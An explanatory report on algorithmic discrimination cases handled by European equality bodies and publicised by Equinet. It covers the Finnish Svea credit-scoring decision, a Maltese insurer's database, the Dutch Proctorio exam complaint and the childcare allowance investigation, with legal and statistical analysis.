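# Algorithmic discrimination cases of European equality bodies, as publicised by Equinet

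## What are equality bodies, and which algorithm cases has Equinet publicised?

An equality body is a national public institution that assists victims of discrimination and promotes equal treatment. EU law requires every member state to have one. Most equality bodies belong to Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, an association based in Brussels. Since 2018, Equinet has publicised cases of algorithmic discrimination, in which a rule or model in software unlawfully disadvantages people because of a protected ground such as sex, age, ethnic origin or disability. The main cases concern credit scoring in Finland, exam-proctoring software and childcare allowances in the Netherlands, and an insurer's customer database in Malta.

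### Equality bodies and their powers

*Equality bodies* (Kádár, 2018) traces these institutions to the EU's Race Directive of 2000, which required member states to set up bodies to promote equal treatment, at first only for racial and ethnic origin. The European Commission notes that three later directives extended the same tasks to sex equality in goods and services, employment and self-employment. None of these directives required much beyond a minimum list of functions. The EU adopted binding standards on independence, resources and powers only in May 2024, in two directives that Equinet's *National Equality Bodies* (2024) presents as a remedy for very uneven protection across Europe.

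Equality bodies differ in what they can do with a complaint. According to Equinet's *Online Directory of European Equality Bodies*, some can bring discrimination cases to court or give judges an expert opinion, others have no standing in court, and some make legally binding decisions. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman takes cases to court. In a case described in Equinet's *Calendar 2025*, it sued an airline whose uniform policy barred a new member of ground staff from wearing a hijab, and the airline settled and paid compensation. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights hears complaints itself. Its decisions read like court judgments but are advisory, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*. Malta's National Commission for the Promotion of Equality (NCPE) investigates complaints and can find them proved.

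In Finland, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman brings cases and the separate National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decides them. The Tribunal can back a prohibition with a conditional fine, which the respondent must pay only if it disobeys. In the credit-scoring case, it set this fine at €100,000. The statement that "an equality body found discrimination" can therefore refer to anything from advice that a company is free to ignore to an order backed by a fine.

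Equinet does not decide cases. Its *Highlights 2024* (2025) reports 47 member equality bodies from 38 countries, which are all 27 EU states and 11 others, including Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. (Its web page on artificial intelligence, which seems to date from 2024, gives the number as 48.) Finland's ombudsmen are members, but the Tribunal is not. The European Commission is Equinet's main funder, and a secretariat in Brussels runs training, working groups and publications.

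### Two kinds of discrimination, and who has to prove them

Nearly every case depends on the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, which *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) explains from the text of the Race Directive. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a comparable person because of a protected ground, for example by refusing to recruit people of a certain ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is unlawful unless it is objectively justified, which means that it has a legitimate aim and that the means of reaching it are appropriate and necessary. The test is based on the rule's effects, so a company is responsible even if it did not know what its software was doing.

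A Dutch case from 2014, which did not involve AI, shows how much the outcome can depend on the justification. Dazure, an insurer, sold life insurance online and set the premium partly by the customer's postcode, because average income in an area helps to predict how long people live. Customers in poorer areas paid more. Since low income correlates with an immigrant background in the Netherlands, people with an immigrant background also paid more on average. The Dutch equality body first ruled out direct discrimination, because the insurer never asked about ethnicity. It then accepted that the postcode rule disadvantaged a protected group, and took advice from two academics who specialised in insurance pricing and health economics. It found the rule lawful because income did predict life expectancy, the disadvantage was proportionate to the aim, and no equally practical alternative existed.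 Customers had no claim based on being poor, because Dutch equal treatment law does not cover discrimination on the ground of income.

Protection also depends on the area of life. In employment, the EU directives cover six grounds: age, disability, sex, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. Someone whom a lender rejects because of age must therefore rely on national law, which in many countries goes further.

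The directives also divide proof into two steps. First, the complainant must establish facts that make discrimination likely enough for a court to presume it. The burden of proof then shifts to the respondent, which must prove that it did not breach equal treatment.

Suppose a telephone company's website asks some new customers for a €200 deposit. Leila, whose parents came from Morocco, has to pay it. She asks around and learns that 24 of 40 customers of Moroccan origin had to pay, compared with 6 of 40 other customers with similar incomes. Her figures do not prove that origin made the difference, but they may well suffice for a presumption of discrimination, which the company then has to rebut. It could produce the rule and show that it is based on unpaid telephone bills and is necessary to limit losses. If it can only say that it bought the software and does not know how it works, it loses,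 because Leila's figures have shifted the burden of proof and any remaining doubt now counts against the company instead of her.

Few real customers could carry out Leila's survey. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues observe that victims may use statistics for the first step but often struggle to obtain them, which is one reason a complainant may need an institution's help.

### How a case travels from a member to the public

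Equinet depends on its members for cases, and it published the Finnish credit decision on its website as ordinary members' news. One post, dated 16 July 2018, reported that the Tribunal had found discrimination in the granting of consumer credit. Another Equinet post on the decision quotes only Kirsi Pimiä, the Ombudsman who had brought the case, and gives the lender's defence, that it had economic reasons, only in her summary. That is normal for a press notice, but readers who want the lender's side need to read the decision.

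According to Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, the network began systematic work on the subject in 2019 and started compiling good practices in 2020. David Coulter of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission drafted the first version of Equinet's *Good Practice Guide* in a taskforce of the working group on communication. A dedicated website followed in 2021, with public videos and a space for members to discuss cases among themselves. In Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), Robin Harms, a senior adviser in the Finnish Ombudsman's office, presents the credit case. In Equinet's *AI Training* (2021), staff of the French, Slovenian and German bodies describe their own work.

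Equinet has also shared cases through training. In February 2022 it held a legal advice clinic where staff of equality bodies worked on cases of suspected algorithmic discrimination with Dee Masters, a litigator who had co-written Equinet's 2020 report on AI. Some of these cases were real and some fictitious, so a case from the clinic cannot serve as evidence until someone traces it to an actual complaint. A training day in December 2022 covered how to spot cases when the people affected often do not know that an algorithm has disadvantaged them. Equinet has also published blog articles and a 2024 handbook on equality data (statistics on how different groups fare).

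More recently the network has turned to short stories for a general audience. Equinet's *Equality Bodies at Work* is a web series to which members can submit their activities through a form, and the 2025 calendar tells twelve such stories, one a month. In its December 2025 newsletter, Equinet (2025) again asked members for material and described the purpose as sharing their "success stories". Members choose what to submit, and they have little reason to submit a complaint that they lost or dropped. The published cases can therefore show that equality law can apply to software, but not how often it does or how often complaints about software fail.

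Not everything Equinet publishes states a common position of its members. A study of institutional architecture (Equinet, 2018) carries a notice that its views are those of its authors. The 2024 brochure on equality bodies attributes its views to the secretariat and adds that individual members may disagree.

On its AI page, Equinet describes "a growing body of cases" concerning banking and insurance algorithms, access to education, facial recognition, a dating application, and the system involved in the Dutch childcare allowances scandal. It gives no names or references for most cases. The banking entry presumably includes the Finnish decision, and the Dutch complaint about proctoring software would fit under either education or facial recognition.

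The dating application is most likely Breeze, a Dutch app with roughly 30,000 active users a month. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Breeze itself went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights because it suspected that its matching algorithm showed dark-skinned users' profiles less often than others. On 6 September 2023, the Institute called this indirect discrimination and told Breeze, which had offered no justification, to prevent it. The Institute accepted the company's suspicion as fact and cited no research, so the decision helps clarify Breeze's duties but provides almost no evidence of the size of the effect.

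Equinet's list does not cover every European decision. For example, it omits the same Institute's decision of 18 February 2025 on Facebook. Dotto (2025) reported for CNN, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that the platform's algorithm had reinforced gender stereotypes by showing advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women.

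### The Maltese joint insurance policy

Only one of the twelve stories in the 2025 calendar, the one for March, is about software. A woman whom Equinet calls Sarah (it changed all the names) had a joint home insurance policy with her male partner. When she gave her identity card number, the insurer's system could not find her. The system stored only one person's details per policy, and it had kept her partner's, although Sarah had deliberately entered her own first.

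She complained to the NCPE. The commission found that the practice was discriminatory and breached the Maltese regulations on equal treatment in access to goods and services. The insurer denied that it had discriminated on purpose, but acknowledged shortcomings in its IT system and promptly updated the system.

Equinet's two-paragraph account does not give the insurer's name, the date of the finding or the number of other women who were missing from their own policies. It also leaves open whether the discrimination was direct or indirect, which depends on why the system chose the man. An instruction to keep the male holder would be direct discrimination. An instruction to keep whichever holder pays the premium would look neutral, but could still be indirect discrimination if men usually pay in joint households. Sarah had entered her details first, so the system did not simply keep the first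 entry. It may still have chosen her partner because he was older or came first in the alphabet, and one couple's case is not enough to tell. Only the insurer could have checked its other joint policies to find out, and the shift of the burden of proof is meant to correct this kind of imbalance.

The insurer's cooperation probably helped. After an investigation, the NCPE's commissioner may dismiss a complaint or find it proved. If the conduct is a criminal offence, the commissioner can report it to the police; otherwise, the commissioner calls on the respondent to act. Equinet's directory entry, *National Commission for the Promotion of Equality*, records that the body has no legal standing before the courts, so it could not have sued an insurer that refused. Malta may reorganise this work. The House of Representatives' *National Commission for Human Rights and Equality Bill* (2026), which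 had its first reading on 30 June 2026, would establish a new commission for human rights and equality.

Nothing in Equinet's account suggests that the Maltese system learned from data. It could hold one name per policy and used some default to choose it. Equinet's headline for the web version refers to gender bias "perpetuated by digital automation", which is more accurate than calling the system AI. The difference hardly matters legally, because discrimination rules apply to practices and their effects, whatever the technique. They cover both a crude default in a customer database and a self-learning matching algorithm such as Breeze's.

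The technique strongly affects how easily a fault can be detected and corrected. Sarah ran into the fault as soon as she gave her card number, and the insurer could correct it with an update. A Breeze user cannot see how often the app shows her profile to other people. Breeze told the Institute that it did not know exactly how its algorithm calculated the chance of a match, and it would have to change that algorithm to comply.

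## What did the Finnish credit-scoring decision establish?

The Finnish decision established that a lender discriminates if it refuses credit because of a score based on the applicant's sex, age, native language and place of residence, without looking at the applicant's own finances. The decision was less clear about whether a lender may use those characteristics alongside financial information.

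### From the refusal to the Tribunal

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* gives the fullest account of the events. In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit. Svea Ekonomi, a Swedish finance company, refused him the credit. When he asked for reasons, Svea first replied that it did not have to give any. It then explained that it had relied on a rating from a credit-scoring service, that such ratings do not take account of an individual's solvency, and that the result might seem unfair to him.

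He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, whose office investigated for more than a year. In February 2017, the Ombudsman publicly asked Svea whether a lender may refuse credit because of where someone lives. According to the Ombudsman, Svea had said that it had based its decision solely on statistics about solvency in the applicant's area. Pasi Väre, Svea's country manager, told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that this was a misunderstanding and that Svea always assessed applicants individually.

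After attempts at a settlement failed, the Ombudsman applied to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The Ombudsman can also decide complaints, but Equinet's directory entry *Non-Discrimination Ombudsman* lists those decisions as not legally binding, so an enforceable order had to come from another body.

The Tribunal issued its decision, number 216/2017, on 21 March 2018. That date appears in Haipola's *Regulating the Black Box* (2019), a law thesis with page references to the decision, and in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish press release that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) republished. AlgorithmWatch places the decision in April.

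### How the score worked

Svea used its own records, the payment defaults listed in the national credit file, and a score from an outside provider. The man had no defaults in Svea's records or the credit file, so the outcome depended on the score.

The scoring system grouped the population by sex, native language, age and place of residence, and calculated the percentage of people in each group with a poor credit history. Applicants received fewer points for belonging to groups where poor credit histories were more common. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The relatively young age and rural address of the applicant in this case also counted against him.

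AlgorithmWatch and Haipola describe this method without giving the point values, so the numbers in this example are invented. An applicant needs 70 points to pass. Men get 20 points and women 30, while Finnish speakers get 20 and Swedish speakers 28. A Finnish-speaking man who gets 15 points for his age and 10 for his address scores 65 and fails. With the same age and address, a Finnish-speaking woman scores 75 and a Swedish-speaking man 73, so both pass. According to AlgorithmWatch, the man in the real case would also have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

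Svea neither asked for the applicant's income nor looked it up, so a high salary could not have raised his score. The company did check for defaults, but his clean record did not make up for the points he lost as a Finnish-speaking man.

### Why the Tribunal found discrimination

The discrimination was direct because Svea's score used the protected characteristics themselves. A woman with the same details would have received the credit, and this was enough to establish discrimination without showing that a neutral-looking rule had an unequal effect.

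The case depended heavily on Finland's Non-Discrimination Act because EU equality law on lending is narrower than the Act. The Act's list of protected grounds, reproduced in Sargeant and Magnusson's *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), includes age and language and ends with "other personal characteristics". Place of residence is not listed and presumably fell under that last phrase.

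The finding of multiple discrimination also gave the Tribunal jurisdiction to judge the four characteristics together. Finland regulates sex discrimination in a separate statute, but the Non-Discrimination Act can apply when sex is one of several grounds. HelpAge International, a charity for older people, points out that the Act does not explicitly mention this kind of combined discrimination, although the Tribunal has recognised it in cases about sex and age.

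Svea relied on an exception in the Act that makes different treatment lawful if it has a basis in legislation, pursues an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. The Tribunal accepted much of this argument, agreeing that lending is a for-profit business and that checking creditworthiness has a legal basis and a legitimate aim.

Svea lost on proportionality because it had ignored information about the man's own finances that would have favoured him. In the Tribunal's view, a creditworthiness check concerns "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A lender cannot replace it with a model of how other people behave. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, the Tribunal said Svea should have considered income, spending, debts, assets, guarantees and employment.

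The Tribunal also examined each characteristic:

- **Age** can be relevant when a lender assesses young people, but it did not justify this refusal.
- **Native language** in practice separates applicants along ethnic lines. The score also put minorities at a disadvantage if their first language was neither Finnish nor Swedish.
- **Place of residence** failed for lack of evidence. Svea had not shown that general data about an area proves anything about one resident's ability to repay. In the Dutch postcode case, by contrast, the insurer Dazure won because income in an area did predict life expectancy.
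- **Sex** was unacceptable in light of *Test-Achats*, a 2011 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums. The Tribunal applied the same principle to a lender.

### Does all credit scoring judge people by groups?

After the decision, Väre told MTV Uutiset that such scoring was very common and that no outside body could set Svea's lending criteria. There is a stronger reply. The Tribunal objected to judging an applicant by the behaviour of others, but every forecast of repayment generalises from other people's behaviour. A lender regards a steady salary as a good sign because earlier borrowers with steady salaries paid their debts. Taken literally, the Tribunal's objection would rule out that inference too.

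The decision is easier to defend on narrower grounds. A borrower's salary affects whether they can pay the next instalment, but their native language does not. If Swedish speakers default less often only because they earn more, language adds nothing to the forecast once the lender knows the applicant's income. Sargeant and Magnusson turn this idea into a general test, under which an input is legitimate only if it would still improve the forecast in a model that already contained the true causes of default. Hair length fails this test because it correlates with sex but has no bearing on repayment. They criticise Svea's score for using whatever data was available instead of the data a good forecast needs.

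That test does not explain the ruling on sex. Finnish men had more payment defaults than women, and part of the gap might remain among men and women with equal incomes. Sargeant and Magnusson exclude sex from the true model because the law forbids its use, but a legal ban cannot change what predicts default. They give a better reason elsewhere in the paper. The ban on direct discrimination applies even where two groups differ in risk, so lenders may have to accept a less accurate forecast to treat people equally.

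Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that lenders can spend little on detailed enquiries when the credit is for a single online purchase. Cost has become a weaker argument against such enquiries since 2015, because Finland now has a Positive Credit Register, a national database of people's loans and incomes. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, reports in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) that all the lenders it examined used the register's income data appropriately.

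The Ombudsman had proposed a compromise under which Svea would examine an applicant's finances only after a negative score. Haipola objects that this would still treat people unequally. If a Swedish-speaking woman and a Finnish-speaking man both earned too little to repay, she would get the credit without any questions about her income, while he would have to disclose his and then be refused. The objection is sound if the first-stage score uses protected characteristics.

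It is unclear whether a lender could lawfully combine the four characteristics with income. AlgorithmWatch interprets the decision as allowing such a score if it is not the only reason for refusing credit. Kirsi Pimiä, then the Ombudsman, likewise told MTV Uutiset that asking for an applicant's sex was not a problem in itself. The Tribunal's reasoning on sex and language suggests a stricter rule, because it applies whether or not the lender also checks income. No court reviewed that reasoning, because Svea announced an appeal but never filed one.

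### Why the case was comparatively easy to prove

Because the inputs were explicit, the Ombudsman did not need a survey of other customers. Anyone who knew the points could change "man" to "woman" and see the refusal become an approval. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, the evidence also showed that the model ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently when their other details were the same. Svea did not deny using such data. Väre openly described place of residence as one component of the score, and it did not help the company that an outside provider had calculated the score. The complainant in the Dutch proctoring case had no such list of inputs.

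In 2017, the Ombudsman warned that scoring by address could also disadvantage ethnic minorities indirectly. That would have been much harder to prove, because the office would have needed data on who lived in the low-scoring areas and how the score affected them. The case could succeed without this evidence because Finnish law allowed a direct challenge to the use of the address.

### The order against Svea

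The Tribunal prohibited Svea from continuing or repeating the practice and backed the ban with the €100,000 conditional fine. Svea had six months to comply after receiving the decision.

The applicant won the case, but neither AlgorithmWatch nor Equinet mentions compensation or a new credit decision. The conditional fine could not have helped him financially, because such fines go to the state. It is also unclear what Svea changed. AlgorithmWatch published its account in January 2019, when the half-year period had almost certainly ended, but did not report that Svea had paid the fine or adopted a new scoring method.

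Equinet's two summaries are accurate on the main points. In its July 2018 post, Equinet presented the missing individual assessment as the core of the case. In its summary of the 2021 video, it added that the discrimination was direct and mentioned the six-month deadline. Both summaries leave out the Tribunal's agreement with lenders that credit checks serve a legitimate aim and that age is sometimes relevant.

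In Equinet's longer 2018 notice, Pimiä summarises the company's defence but leaves out its legal argument based on the Act's exception. She also refers to artificial intelligence, but AlgorithmWatch and Haipola describe only points based on group percentages.

### The separate data protection order

In spring 2019, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, a different authority, also ruled against Svea. The two cases are easy to confuse because both complainants wanted to buy building supplies. The second complainant was an 83-year-old man, according to GDPR Register, a compliance website that summarised a report in the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat*. Svea refused him credit and then refused to explain its automated decision, which it called a trade secret.

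According to the EDPB release, the Data Protection Ombudsman found that Svea could not use a fixed upper age limit, because age alone does not show whether people can or will pay. The Ombudsman also classified Svea's online service as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It ordered Svea to change how it processed personal data in credit assessments and to tell the complainant the system's logic, its role in the decision and its consequences for him. In an inquiry opened on its own initiative, the Ombudsman found that Svea's notices to applicants in general were too vague and ordered the company to change them.

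Svea did not appeal the order and had to report its changes by 30 April 2019. The order gave applicants a way to learn how the system had reached its result, which the Tribunal's prohibition had not done.

Svea told the authority that its automatic processing had not considered the applicant's financial position. This resembles the practice the Tribunal had prohibited a year earlier, but it does not prove that Svea disobeyed, because the press release does not include the date of the refusal or the period Svea was describing.

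### Credit scoring in Finland since the decision

In 2018, Pimiä said that other lenders used similar scoring and that her office planned to examine them. Few public cases seem to have followed. In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis (2025) describes the Svea decision as the only well-known Finnish judgment on discrimination and automated decisions.

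Despite the shortage of cases, FIN-FSA found in its 2025 review that some lenders had still not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law. The review relied on lenders' own answers, and they had little reason to exaggerate this failing. FIN-FSA told these lenders to correct the shortcomings but did not say how many there were or which criteria they used.

Applicants should at least find it easier to learn why a lender has rejected them. Under the amended Consumer Protection Act, which applies from November 2026, lenders must generally give their reasons in writing if the consumer asks.

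## How can discrimination be shown when the software is closed to view?

In the Finnish credit case, anyone who knew the points could see that sex and language had changed the result. When outsiders cannot examine the software, a complainant has to argue from its effects. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has handled two well-known cases of this kind. In one, a student had trouble with exam software, and the Institute eventually accepted that the software had not discriminated against her. In the other, it analysed records on every recipient of a childcare benefit and found a presumption of discrimination, which the tax authority no longer always contests.

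### A student whom the webcam check could not find

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) in 2020/21, when the pandemic had moved most exams online. To prevent cheating, the university used Proctorio, a commercial program that monitors students through their webcams. Before each exam, a face detection algorithm checked whether someone was sitting at the computer. Face detection only looks for a face, whereas face recognition also tries to identify the person. Press reports on the case often confuse the two. Pocornie, who is Black, repeatedly got the messages "face not found" and "room too dark". Several times the program also shut her out during an exam, and she had to log in again. She ended up taking exams with a lamp shining in her face.

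The university rejected her complaint. In July 2022 she went to the Institute with the support of the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group (NL Times, *Webcam exam software "discriminatory," doesn't recognize darker skin tones, says student*, 2022).

In an interim judgment of 7 December 2022, the Institute found a presumption of discrimination. Its press release, published in English in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), cites two facts. Both sides agreed that the software had caused the student trouble several times, and academic research showed that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. Neither fact would have been enough alone, because many students have login problems and general research cannot show what happened on one laptop. Together they made skin colour a plausible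 explanation, which is enough for the first step of proof.

The Institute could rely on general research because of *Schuch-Ghannadan*, a 2019 judgment of the EU Court of Justice in a case against the Medical University of Vienna. Under that judgment, people may use general data if they cannot be expected to obtain more precise figures. Pocornie had no effective way to examine Proctorio. Ilieva's *Handbook on Identifying and Using Equality Data in Legal Casework* (2024) reports that Pocornie submitted some of the research and the Institute found the rest itself. Another adjudicator might not have looked for more. Ilieva also reports that the Institute's staff disagree about gathering such data unasked, and that some consider it too activist for a judge.

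The university had asked Proctorio's supplier, which denied any discrimination and cited an external study. The supplier had not published the study, so neither Pocornie nor the Institute could check how many dark-skinned people it covered or in what lighting. The study therefore did nothing to dispel the presumption of discrimination.

The university also argued that its login records showed Pocornie had not taken exceptionally long to log in or had an exceptional number of restarts. In Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), it said that an unstable internet connection was a better explanation than skin colour, and that no other student had made a similar complaint about skin colour. The Institute found the records incomplete. Pocornie's average login time was 2.2 minutes, but the university had not given the average for the other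 students in the same exams or shown how widely their times varied. It had not provided this information for restarts either. Other students had seen similar errors, but this did not help the university's case because those errors could have had other causes.

The university got ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated. Ilieva adds that the Institute wanted data on how the algorithm performed on different skin tones.

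### Why the university won on the software

The Institute gave its final judgment on 17 October 2023. The university had by then supplied the missing comparison with other students' login times, and the Institute accepted that Pocornie had not had more problems than they did. She had taken longer over the check in one exam and had needed to restart, but the Institute attributed this to other causes, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). It left open the possibility that software such as Proctorio might discriminate in other situations.

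Critics mainly objected to this narrow focus. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that the university's evidence was a statistical analysis by one of its own professors. Bits of Freedom had reviewed the analysis for the Racism and Technology Center and concluded that it did not show the software to be free of discrimination. The group regretted that the Institute had looked only at Pocornie's case instead of examining how the software worked for dark-skinned people generally.

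The objection to the professor's employer is the weaker part of this criticism, because a respondent with the burden of proof will nearly always have to produce its own evidence. The objection about scope is more serious. If face detection takes somewhat longer on average for dark-skinned students, one student's login time can still fall within the normal range, so her result would be weak evidence about the group.

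Login times can also hide the disadvantage Pocornie complained of. She told Times Higher Education that she had to sit with a light in her face, while her white fellow students did not. If the light helped the software to find her, it would have brought her login time closer to theirs, and comparing login times would not reveal the extra step she had to take.

Jansen Reventlow (2023), in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, goes further and accuses the Institute of trusting a technology company over a Black woman's experience. This accusation is not quite fair on the question of proof, because the Institute had refused to rely on the supplier's study, but it is fairer on the university's duty to check the product before using it. Ad Valvas reports in *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* that the Institute did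 not blame the university for failing to screen Proctorio, because the university had acted under pressure from the pandemic and relied on the company's information. Jansen Reventlow also cites a test by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws in which Proctorio had trouble with Black faces, but gives no figures.

Pocornie did win on the handling of her complaint. The university took seven months to start dealing with it, although it then moved fairly quickly. According to Ad Valvas, the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The Institute has long treated careful handling of discrimination complaints as part of the duty not to discriminate, so the finding need not mean that someone ignored her because she was Black, and an institution can breach the duty even if the original complaint fails. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised to her and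 promised to review the complaints procedure, but described the fault only as a lack of care.

Equinet used the case in the chapter on equality bodies' practice in Ilieva's handbook. The handbook presents it as a good example of how general data can support a presumption of discrimination when one person's experience fits a known pattern. It reports that the university later rebutted the presumption, but leaves out the finding about the complaint.

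The same chapter describes a British case in which the Equality and Human Rights Commission paid for a claimant's lawyers. The lawyers cited tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which software misidentified faces classified as African-American or Asian 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The parties settled, so no court decided whether such figures would have been enough.

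### The childcare allowance investigation

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance for childcare. The department of the tax authority that paid it pursued suspected fraud so harshly that some parents had to repay very large sums over small mistakes. A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" in 2020, and the government resigned. From December 2020, several dozen people asked the Institute to decide whether the department had also discriminated against them because of their origin.

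These parents had even less information than Pocornie. A parent's file often showed when checks had begun but not what had prompted them, according to College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the Institute's summary of its findings. The Institute therefore opened an investigation on its own initiative in spring 2021. Alexander Hoogenboom, then its general legal counsel, described the method on Equinet's blog in November 2022.

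Other authorities had already examined one of the systems, the risk classification model. This self-learning algorithm scored applications and sent those with high scores to an official for a manual check. According to a paper published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024), the department shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. In the same month, the Data Protection Authority found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it imposed a fine in December 2021.

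The Institute instead asked whether people of foreign descent had in practice faced more checks and harsher treatment, which it could answer without access to any code. College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) gives the results for all 527,838 recipients of the allowance in 2014 and all 664,036 in 2018. The department took about five months to provide the first set of data and about another five to provide the second. The Institute's analysts had to work on the department's computers.

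The department held no records of ethnicity, so the Institute had to use other data to group people by descent. It counted people as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or if they had received their citizen service number after 1 January 1989 for a reason other than birth. It counted everyone else as being of Dutch descent, including children born in the Netherlands to immigrants if the children held only Dutch nationality. This method was crude, but it let the Institute make a comparison that Pocornie could not, because universities do not record their students' skin colour.

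The choice of groups also had a legal purpose. In social protection, Dutch equality law covers only race, which includes descent but not nationality. The Data Protection Authority had found discrimination by nationality but not by race. If the Institute had taken the same view, it could not have judged the complaints. It argued that a practice that mainly affects people of foreign descent distinguishes by race. The EU Court has rejected a similar argument about rules that separate citizens of the European Economic Area from other foreigners, but the Institute considered that to be a different comparison.

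### From a two-by-two table to an odds ratio

For each kind of check, the Institute sorted people into a table with two rows for descent and two columns for the outcome. The "high allowance, high risk" rule is a convenient example. It was a simple rule that selected applications with large allowances for a manual check. In 2018 it selected 2.13% of recipients of foreign descent and 0.61% of those of Dutch descent. For 10,000 people in each group, the table looks like this:

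| | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign descent | 213 | 9,787 |
| Dutch descent | 61 | 9,939 |

The Institute then applied a chi-square test, which measures how far the number of people in each of the four cells differs from the number expected if selection had nothing to do with descent. A large result means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Every comparison was statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001.

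When the groups are very large, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Suppose that a department checks 11.4% of one group and 11.0% of another. With 250,000 people in each group, the chi-square value is about 20, well above the 10.8 needed for a probability below 0.001. With 1,000 people in each, the same percentages give about 0.08, which is no evidence of a real difference. The test can show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but a court also needs to know whether the gap is large.

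The Institute measured the size of the difference between the groups with the odds ratio. The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. For people of foreign descent, the odds are 213/9,787, or 0.0218, and for people of Dutch descent they are 61/9,939, or 0.0061. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.5. The Institute got 3.52 from unrounded data.

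An odds ratio of 3.52 does not strictly mean "3.52 times more likely", although the Institute's report and Equinet's blog both use similar wording. Dividing the percentage selected in one group by the percentage selected in the other shows how many times as likely the first group is to be selected. The result is close to the odds ratio when selection is rare, but the two differ more when it is common. If an authority checks 90% of one group and 50% of another, the first group is 1.8 times as likely to be checked, but the odds ratio is 9.

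The Institute's main results show both situations. The "ratio" column here divides the rounded percentages:

| Check | Year | Foreign descent | Dutch descent | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 2014 | 2.69% | 0.33% | 8.2 | 8.39 |
| Risk classification model | 2018 | 0.91% | 0.16% | 5.7 | 5.74 |
| High allowance, high risk | 2014 | 2.63% | 0.48% | 5.5 | 5.60 |
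| High allowance, high risk | 2018 | 2.13% | 0.61% | 3.5 | 3.52 |
| CAF fraud programme | 2014 | 1.05% | 0.07% | 15 | 16.10 |
| All checks together | 2014 | 21.38% | 11.03% | 1.9 | 2.19 |
| All checks together | 2018 | 23.02% | 18.33% | 1.3 | 1.33 |

CAF, which had ended by 2018, investigated suspected fraud around childcare organisations and childminding agencies. Most people in the "all checks" rows faced none of the listed checks, but went through a routine check before the department set the final amount of their allowance. The gap for that check was much smaller, at 16.56% against 10.37% in 2014.

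The table shows why press reports gave such different figures. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, wrote that parents of foreign descent were eight times as likely to be seen as potential fraudsters. The arithmetic is nearly right, but the figure applies only to the risk model in 2014, which selected fewer than 3 in 100 of these parents. Reports of "up to two times" match the 2014 figure for all checks combined, which the Institute's summary also rounds to two. Ilieva's handbook mixes up two checks. It gives 3.52 for 2018 and 16 times for 2014, but the second figure is for CAF. The high-allowance rule had an odds ratio of 5.60 in 2014.

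### How large a gap is large enough?

EU case law asks whether a rule affects a "considerably greater" percentage of the protected group, without saying how much greater. To make its odds ratios easier to judge, the Institute imagined two groups of equal size. With an odds ratio of 3.52, the share of selected people who are of foreign descent is 3.52/(3.52 + 1), or 0.78. Of every 100 people selected, 78 would be of foreign descent and 22 of Dutch descent. (The formula should really use the ratio of the percentages, but for such a rare outcome the answer is the same.)

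According to Hoogenboom, the Institute treated a shift of more than 25 points from an even split as significant, which amounts to requiring an odds ratio above 3. Hoogenboom cites no judgment to support this threshold, and another body could defend a different one.

The gap was large enough in every practice except the routine check. For that check, the Institute relied on an alternative test in EU law, under which a smaller gap is enough if it persists over a long period. The Institute had measured the gap over only two years, which is weak evidence for such a finding.

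After selection, officials could also mark a parent's debt as due to "intent or gross negligence", which ruled out a repayment plan based on what the parent could afford. A later sample suggested that about 94% of these labels were wrong. The odds ratio for receiving the label was 6.99 in 2014 and 5.08 in 2018. The Institute had to find the labels by searching officials' free-text notes and probably missed some.

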